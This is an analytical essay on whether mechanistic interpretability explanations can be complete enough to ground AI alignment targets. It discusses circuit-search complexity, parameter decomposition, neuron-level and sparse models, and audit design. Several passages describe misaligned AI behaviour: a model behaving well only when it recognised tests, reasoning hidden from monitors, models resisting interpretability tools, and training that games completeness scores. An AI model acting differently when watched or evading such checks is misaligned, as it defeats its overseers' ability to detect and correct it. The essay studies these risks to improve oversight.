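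These searches take a long time partly because the underlying problems are inherently hard. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many questions that researchers ask about circuits. One is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on one particular input. For multi-layer perceptrons, this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

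Many of the questions remain hard for networks with few layers, and many are hard to answer even approximately. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input can make the problem even harder.

Finding a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour is trivial without a size limit, because the whole network is such a circuit. The task becomes difficult when the circuit must be both small and faithful. Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easier goal, which is to find a circuit with at least one component that it needs to reproduce the behaviour. A search can find one using a number of tests that grows only logarithmically with the network's size, but the circuit may contain many superfluous components.

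These worst-case results show that no known fast method works for every network, though training may produce networks that are easier than the worst case. They still give reason to doubt that a fast search that has worked on some models has found the smallest or only circuit in another.

### Components that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid reconstruction error by splitting up the network's weights instead of its activations. Braun and others introduced the first version in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes that version as a search for components that sum to the original weights, where each component is as simple as possible and each input needs as few of them as possible. For each input, the method used gradients to pick the most important components, ran the network with only those, and trained them to reproduce the original output.

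Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version to a complete, if small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each term UVᵀ is a subcomponent that reads from one direction and writes to another. Δ is what the subcomponents don't reproduce, so including it always makes the sum exact, as an error node does in an attribution graph. Unlike with an error node, training pushes Δ towards zero and requires the network to work without it.

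A second trained network predicts which subcomponents matter for each token. Removing any combination of the others, fully or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate component for every training input, built to give the right output on that input alone. Running one component at a time would reproduce the model perfectly but explain nothing. The requirement rules this out because the supposedly irrelevant components must not change the output when they are left in.

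The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices but not the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. It has about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) matter at each token position. Δ holds very little of the model's computation, since the loss is 2.72 without it, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model reached a loss of 2.72 after 82% of its training compute.

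Most of the remainder is in the other 98% of the subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that mattered for each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training compute. This still compares well with the SAE that reduced GPT-4 to the equivalent of 10% of its training compute, since that SAE replaced a single layer and this method covers nearly the whole model. However, percentages from such different models aren't strictly comparable.

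They also searched for the most damaging way to remove subcomponents that supposedly don't matter. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output was unrelated to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues would like better robustness but argue against demanding complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit random interference between unused parts. Their argument is fair, since the search alters the network rather than the input and so doesn't show that the intact model ever behaves this way. But the search does show that at least some of the "unimportant" subcomponents aren't inert.

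One case study shows how a small explanation can mislead. Given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. A graph of 14 subcomponents also predicts the bracket when everything else is switched off in the usual way, but it fails completely when the search selects what to switch off. In a larger graph, the usual test made an essential step look unnecessary. Removing the subcomponents that write the second attention layer's output at "v" left the predicted probability at almost 1, but removing them from the real model cut the model's probability from 0.547 to 0.015.

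Parameter decomposition also divides up attention, often into subcomponents that span several heads. This fills an important gap, because attribution graphs built from transcoders take attention patterns as given. But Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show only how strongly one subcomponent influences another. They omit how subcomponents interact inside the MLPs' nonlinear functions, so the model's output can't be calculated from them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their explanations as incomplete for this reason.

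### Using the network's own neurons

An MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so an explanation in terms of neurons needs no error term and no extra training. Arora and colleagues found a circuit for subject-verb agreement with only about 200 neurons. They also found that neurons had compared poorly in earlier work in large part because it used the MLP's output, after the final matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activity before that step made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes.

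Arora and colleagues keep the other neurons in the model, however, and hold each one at its average activity. The circuit's good scores depend on these averages, which the network computes and the circuit doesn't explain.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have since made a broader case for neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence against this. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. Tigges and colleagues ran a test on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which sends each token through a few of its many "expert" MLPs. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only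 2.9%.

For a model with a loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise means the typical probability of the right token falls by about 6%. The test did not alter one expert, which processes every token.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked how the result changes with size, using 23 open models and the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. Both figures are far above the 7.8% for the Qwen model. A complete account of a single prediction in a large model would therefore have a very long list of parts, even if every part were easy to understand.

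Each neuron also needs a label, and a label can leave things out even when the list of neurons is complete. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron adds the token "John" both when the model recalls the author of the fourth Gospel and when it recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so someone who relied on it would miss what the neuron contributes to the answer.

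Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, not only at what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. This is encouraging, but a neuron can still serve different functions at different times. Tigges and colleagues found a "Colorado" neuron that also has a rare "Tornado" mode. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but wrong whenever the neuron is in that rare mode.

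How often such cases turn up depends on the prompts researchers choose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this in response to Goodfire, pointing out that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that does one thing on ordinary text may do another on text that nobody sampled, and the limits on random sampling also apply to the neuron's label.

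Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. Facts are therefore spread across many interpretable neurons, and an explanation that lists only the strongest few will probably omit others that could supply the same fact.

Anthropic, which did much to develop full decomposition, now gives it less priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

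### Training networks to be sparse

Researchers can train a network that is simpler to describe instead of looking for a simple description of an existing one. Gao et al. (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, which produced compact circuits. *Sparse Transformer* instead limits how many neurons can be active. Its main model has five layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, but only the eight most active neurons in a layer can contribute at each token. The model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

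As a test of how understandable the neurons were, a language model described each neuron from examples and then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Neurons in an ordinary model with the same number of neurons scored 66.7%, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity rather than size.

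The circuits are small too. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons met the same standard, and the median size was 12 neurons. But with the 11 neurons removed from the model, "eat" kept 20% of its original probability. So even in a model built to be readable, a very faithful circuit can leave out another way the model reaches the answer. The limit on active neurons also doesn't apply to attention.

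The model's real units are known, so the study could check whether other tools find them. A transcoder with the right number of features reproduced one layer's output with an error of 1%, but the cosine similarity between each neuron's true output direction and the closest one in the transcoder averaged only 0.71. For an SAE with an error of 3.8%, the average was 0.47. A very low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a description uses the network's own parts.

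The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model with the same loss. By the study's estimate, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires MLPs about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant, which might be acceptable. But the evidence comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories, and nobody knows whether the same tradeoff holds for the models that people use.

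If companies keep using ordinary models, an explanation of a sparse model helps only to the extent that the two work alike. The study tested a favourable case by training a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons, so labels for the sparse neurons couldn't simply be carried over. There is even less reason to expect two separately trained models to share mechanisms, and a complete account of the sparse model could still miss something that only the ordinary model does.

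## Whether an alignment target can require completeness

### From mapped variables to conduct

Suppose a company sets a mechanism-based alignment target for its chat model, which requires that the model's "request is harmful" variable be on whenever a request is harmful, and that this variable lead to refusal. Researchers locate the variable and confirm both points. Whether the model refuses still depends on the rest of the network.

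Let m(x) be the lead in logits that the abstraction predicts for refusing over complying with request x. Let r(x) be the difference between the model's real lead and that prediction. By definition,

real lead = m(x) + r(x).

If the abstraction describes its own variables correctly, r(x) is the remainder's effect on the decision. Suppose the target guarantees that m(x) is at least 3 for every harmful request. The model is then certain to refuse them all only if r(x) always stays above −3. A property of the mapped variables therefore carries over to the model's behavior only if the remainder cannot overturn it.

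This argument is an inference from the definition of an abstraction, and it requires less than completeness. The remainder can be very large as long as it favours refusal or never lowers refusal's lead enough to reverse the decision. A remainder that lowers the lead by 2 cannot reverse the decision when the guaranteed lead is 3, but it can when the guaranteed lead is 1.

Some alignment targets do require a more complete explanation. In an earlier example, the target was that refusal should depend on whether a request is harmful, not on whether the model has recognised a test. Suppose some omitted attention heads detect tests and add 0.5 to the lead for refusing. Even if they never change a decision, the model violates the target, because the target rules out any such influence. By contrast, a target that only requires some mechanism to be present can be checked by examining that mechanism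 alone.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, nearly propose a mechanism-based target. They want auditors and certifiers to verify "internal alignment" as well as behaviour. In one example, an auditor checks that a model's bias-detection circuits activate appropriately across demographic groups. But a hiring model could pass that check and still mark applicants down for their postcode through an undescribed pathway.

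Barez and colleagues write that mechanistic methods help to verify and control a model, but that understanding its refusal circuits doesn't tell anyone what the model should value. Most of the other positions below concern research priorities or evidence about safety, so applying them to alignment targets requires a further inference.

### Leaving out nothing that has an effect

The strictest requirement is that the abstraction omit no cause of the model's output. This is attractive because nobody has to guess in advance which mechanism is dangerous or which input will trigger it. A complete explanation would include the heads that respond to requests written as code, even if nobody thought to test such requests.

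Barez and colleagues call research that aims at this kind of comprehensive understanding "ambitious interpretability", and they take a 2025 essay by Leo Gao as its main statement. Its supporters argue that partial understanding can't guarantee that future systems are safe, because only full understanding can rule out hidden failures or deception. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar long-term goal, the equivalent of an extremely accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

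These are research goals rather than a demand that every released model come with a complete explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, Gao plans to start with loose measures of success and adopt stricter ones as methods improve. Gao also concedes that current tools fall far short of the coverage needed.

Taken literally, a completeness requirement rules out every abstraction. Almost any active neuron changes some logit by a tiny amount, which makes it a cause of the output, and a model that includes every such cause is the network itself. Barez and colleagues call the step from a network to a human-readable causal model inherently lossy, and add that nobody knows how much it discards or how much the discarded part matters. To estimate that, researchers would already need the understanding of the network that the abstraction was supposed to give them.

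Even in toy networks, researchers have had trouble telling whether an explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as doing one reshuffle of a set of objects after another. In 2023, Chughtai and others explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, a branch of algebra. In 2024, Stander and others argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, Wilson Wu and others showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader framework that covered them. An auditor who had certified the first explanation as complete would have been wrong, even though careful reverse engineering supported it.

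One answer is that the only complete model is the network itself, but that this is not a problem. If the neurons are legible, as Cammarata argues, people could read the network directly. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

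That would be remarkable progress, but it wouldn't satisfy a requirement to leave nothing out. The model has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, so 2–4% of the poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000. An auditor could also know each neuron's main job without knowing what thousands of them do together. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it.

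A better answer is to require an account only of the causes that could change the decision, which is all the argument about refusal needed. A neuron that moves the lead by 0.001 could be left out safely, provided that thousands of other omitted neurons don't move it in the same direction. But someone then has to specify which decisions matter and how large an effect on them is too large to omit.

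### A limit on the remainder's effect

A developer could name the behaviours that matter and require the remainder's effect on each to stay below a limit. An engineer calculating the load on a bridge also leaves out a great deal and allows a margin for it. Barez and colleagues similarly think developers should generally be allowed to deploy AI systems on the basis of "rigorously defined pragmatic thresholds", with exceptions such as high-stakes domains. They don't propose a threshold for the remainder in particular, and their exceptions cover many of the cases where people would most want one.

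The verdict can depend almost entirely on how the developer measures the remainder's effect. Suppose the chat model's guaranteed lead for refusing is 3 logits, and the developer has set a limit of 1 logit on the effect. One harmful request in 1,000 is written as code. On those requests the remainder lowers the lead by 8 logits, so the model complies with every one. On all others it has no effect.

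| What the developer measures | Effect | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all harmful requests | 0.008 | Yes |
| Average over a test set without code | 0 | Yes |
| Average over requests written as code | 8 | No |
| Largest effect on any harmful request | 8 | No |

All four rows describe the same model. A company that wanted to pass could choose either of the first two measures without falsifying anything.

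Published measures of completeness leave similar choices open. One that Barez and colleagues suggest is behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which changing the identified components has an effect of at least τ:

coverage = average over inputs of 1[|effect of the identified components| ≥ τ].

If the effects on four prompts are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, coverage is 100% when τ is 0.4 and 50% when τ is 1.5. Barez and colleagues admit that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration. A more serious weakness for an alignment target is that coverage measures the effects of the described part but not those of the remainder. In the refusal example, changing the "harmful" variable could shift the logits substantially on every request, including those written as code. Coverage would then be 100%, but the model would still comply with the code requests.

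The developer can avoid some of this by deriving the limit from the target. With a guaranteed lead of 3, the remainder must never lower the lead by 3 or more on any request the target covers. This settles the size of the limit, and it rules out averaging. It also gives the developer another way to comply, which is to strengthen the described mechanism until the remainder can no longer overturn it. (A model trained this way might also refuse more harmless requests, so the target would have to cover those too.)

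What the target covers remains a problem. Random sampling can limit how often failures occur on similar inputs, and proofs that cover every input in a set have so far worked only for small networks. A limit that sounds strict for single answers can also be loose for an AI agent, which may take many steps to finish a task. If the remainder overturns one decision in 10,000 and failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of 1,000 decisions is

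1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Naming behaviours in advance also brings back the guesswork that the strictest requirement avoided. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that picks the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none of them causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. The team could be wrong because features with harmless-looking descriptions can also contribute to deception. A limit on named behaviours can work well for known hazards but gives no assurance about unnamed ones.

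### Running the explained model instead

If the remainder is the problem, the developer could remove it by deploying the explained model in place of the original. The public would then use the same model that the auditors examined.

Using the replacement model in place of the original would also help with what Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. Finding no deception circuit in a replacement model doesn't show that the original has none, since the two may reach the same outputs in different ways. If people use the replacement, it no longer matters whether the original works the same way.

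Models that run on SAE or transcoder reconstructions have so far predicted text much less well than the originals. Few companies would voluntarily accept that loss of capability while their competitors ran the originals.

The loss might also affect safety. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the malware request with scrambled spelling, it probably recognised the request through computation that the features failed to capture. Without that computation, Haiku might not recognise the request and might comply with it. This is a guess, since nobody has reported that experiment on Haiku. But developers shouldn't assume that the remainder contains only dangers, because some of a model's good conduct may depend on it.

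Nor does swapping in transcoders remove the whole remainder, because it gets rid of the reconstruction error but keeps the unexplained attention.

Sengupta and colleagues propose designing models to be readable from the start. Their design constraints include separate modules that people can inspect, sparse activity, a limit on how many features share a unit, and "audit hooks" that keep permanent records of the model's internal states. They write in one place that these constraints trade off against raw capacity, but in another that such models may become transparent without sacrificing capability. The sparse model trained on children's stories supports the first statement better, since it needed many more neurons than an ordinary model with the same loss.

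Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether models built to be interpretable can ever be completely understood. Even if a developer removes every undescribed part, somebody still has to work out the combined effects of millions of described parts. If the developer then fine-tunes the model to recover lost capability, the weights change, and part of the description may no longer be true.

A more promising use is to give the explained model a small role as a gate. A capable but poorly understood model could propose actions, and the simple, fully described model could decide which to allow. If every action has to pass through the gate, a property of the gate's variables carries over to the whole system's behaviour. For example, the developer could guarantee that no payment above a certain sum goes out without a person's approval. The guarantee is limited by what the gate can recognise.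 It can easily check the size of a payment, but a model simple enough to explain completely may be too simple to tell whether software is malicious.

### Partial evidence without completeness

Many interpretability researchers now work on the assumption that complete explanations won't arrive in time. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the field's useful results had come from highly incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse engineering still felt far out of reach. They allowed that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and they didn't say it should stop.

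In remarks reproduced in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sees no realistic way for researchers to understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees that some people want. Talking to 80,000 Hours, Nanda recommended combining several methods, including probes, that each add some confidence.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction, and Lindsey explains why. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team has also had to investigate incidents, including cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people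 and systems, and it can't put off this kind of work until it has a complete explanation.

The first example from Nanda and colleagues shows that incomplete evidence can be useful. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%.

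Incomplete mechanistic evidence is generally much more useful for refuting a claim of safety than for establishing one. The researchers could tell from one successful intervention that the 0% was misleading, without knowing how the rest of the model worked. They would need to know far more to show that 8% was the true rate, because the model might recognise tests in other ways that the subtraction left intact. Nanda and colleagues describe the fix as partial.

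Barez and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should report how much of the computation they examined. An analysis that covered 30% of the computation does not justify the claim "No deception circuit exists." A narrower claim, such as "No deception circuit was found among the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores," can be true and makes clear which parts were not examined. Barez and colleagues also want developers to combine mechanistic analysis with behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal verification.

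How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same cases as the first. If a behavioural test and a probe each miss 10% of dangerous cases independently, only 1% of those cases escape both. But if researchers built both from the same prompts, and none of those prompts looked like code, both could miss the same 10%, and the second check would add almost nothing. Lindsey's observations suggest a further risk of shared failure, since tests that rely on a model's written reasoning may all weaken at once as models write less of it down.

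Evidence on whether mechanistic tools improve audits is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which current mechanistic tools did not clearly help AI agents investigate other models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) got a better result in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a tool that translates activations into text. Agents with the tool beat the baselines on a benchmark where they had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed even without access to the data that had made it misaligned. But the benchmark's designers knew that the model had a problem to find. If an alignment target excludes hidden goals, auditors also have to assess models that may not have any.

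*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects to the whole approach. It argues that if interpretability has to beat methods that need fewer resources on practical tasks, work will survive for meeting that standard rather than for producing understanding. It recommends that researchers commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. This is a reasonable worry about how a field spends its effort, but it is a weaker objection to using partial evidence in a safety decision, because the people making that decision need the best evidence available now.

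An alignment target can require completeness even when the evidence that a model meets it is partial. A developer can require that no mechanism in the model overturn its refusals, even though nobody can fully verify this, just as an airline can require that its engines not fail. The evidence determines how confident anyone should be that the model meets the target, and how much access or autonomy the model should get. This distinction between target and evidence is again an inference, but it fits the way Barez and colleagues separate specifying what a model should do from verifying it.

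A completeness requirement is still useful because it defines what counts as a violation. If auditors find attention heads that make the model comply with requests written as code, the developer can't dismiss the finding by saying that the "harmful" variable worked perfectly. But people may treat the requirement as met because nobody has found a violation. To prevent that, the developer has to publish what the search covered along with what it found.

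### Training for a high completeness score

Once a company needs a high enough completeness score to release a model, it has a reason to train the model to raise that score. The score can then rise while computation moves to places the score doesn't cover.

A network could easily be trained to improve its attribution graph scores without people understanding any more of it, because the scores penalise error nodes but take attention patterns as given. The network could move some of its hard-to-describe computation from the MLPs into the computation that sets its attention patterns, which would leave fewer error nodes in the graph.

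The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) could improve for an even less meaningful reason. Training could add one high-variance, easily reconstructed direction to the activations, like the dominant directions that many language models already have. If that direction held 90% of the total variance, an FVU of 30% would fall to 3%, although the sparse autoencoder would miss just as much of the original content as before.

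Ablation completeness has a different loophole. A network could get a perfect score by becoming fragile, with every part of the task depending on every other part. These loopholes are predicted from how the scores are calculated, not observed in experiments. Barez and colleagues raise the related possibility that sufficiently capable models may learn to resist published or deployed interpretability methods, for instance by spreading a computation across many components. They compare this to models learning to recognise tests.

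Sengupta and colleagues mention that people can manipulate SHAP, an older, popular method for scoring how much each input feature contributed to a decision. They can make a model base its decisions on a sensitive attribute while SHAP attributes those decisions to harmless features. Sengupta and colleagues' proposal to impose interpretability during training therefore needs protection against the same problem, especially if auditors use the scores that the developer trained on.

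The risk is smaller when only the explanation is trained and the network stays fixed, because training then cannot move the network's computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions. By their measures, the descriptions still became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested.

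So optimising a score doesn't always ruin it. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that the describing model can still make things up. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words, and an invented detail might survive training because it doesn't make the reconstruction worse.

Researchers can also try to improve a score without training anything on it directly. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and they now think they would have progressed faster if they had not judged the work by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Their error figures improved, but they couldn't say what a lower error that was still above zero meant, or how low it had to be. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Nanda's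 talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, recommends grounding research in such tasks, which can be checked on today's models. Cammarata also advises against directly optimising the share of neurons that have a single function.

One precaution is to keep the measure used for approval out of training. Auditors could fit new SAEs or transcoders to the finished model, choose ablations and prompts that the developer hasn't seen, and search for the inputs on which the explanation does worst. This would catch a model that had adapted to one score. It would be less effective against computation that every available method misses, such as whatever determines attention patterns.

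The precaution also wears out with use. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing an audit by luck. If the developer retrains after each failure and tries again, the chance that at least one of 20 flawed versions passes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%,

assuming that the attempts are independent. The developer never trained on the audit's score, but choosing the version that passed has much the same effect. An auditor would have to count the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and a developer who runs the audit privately has little reason to report them.
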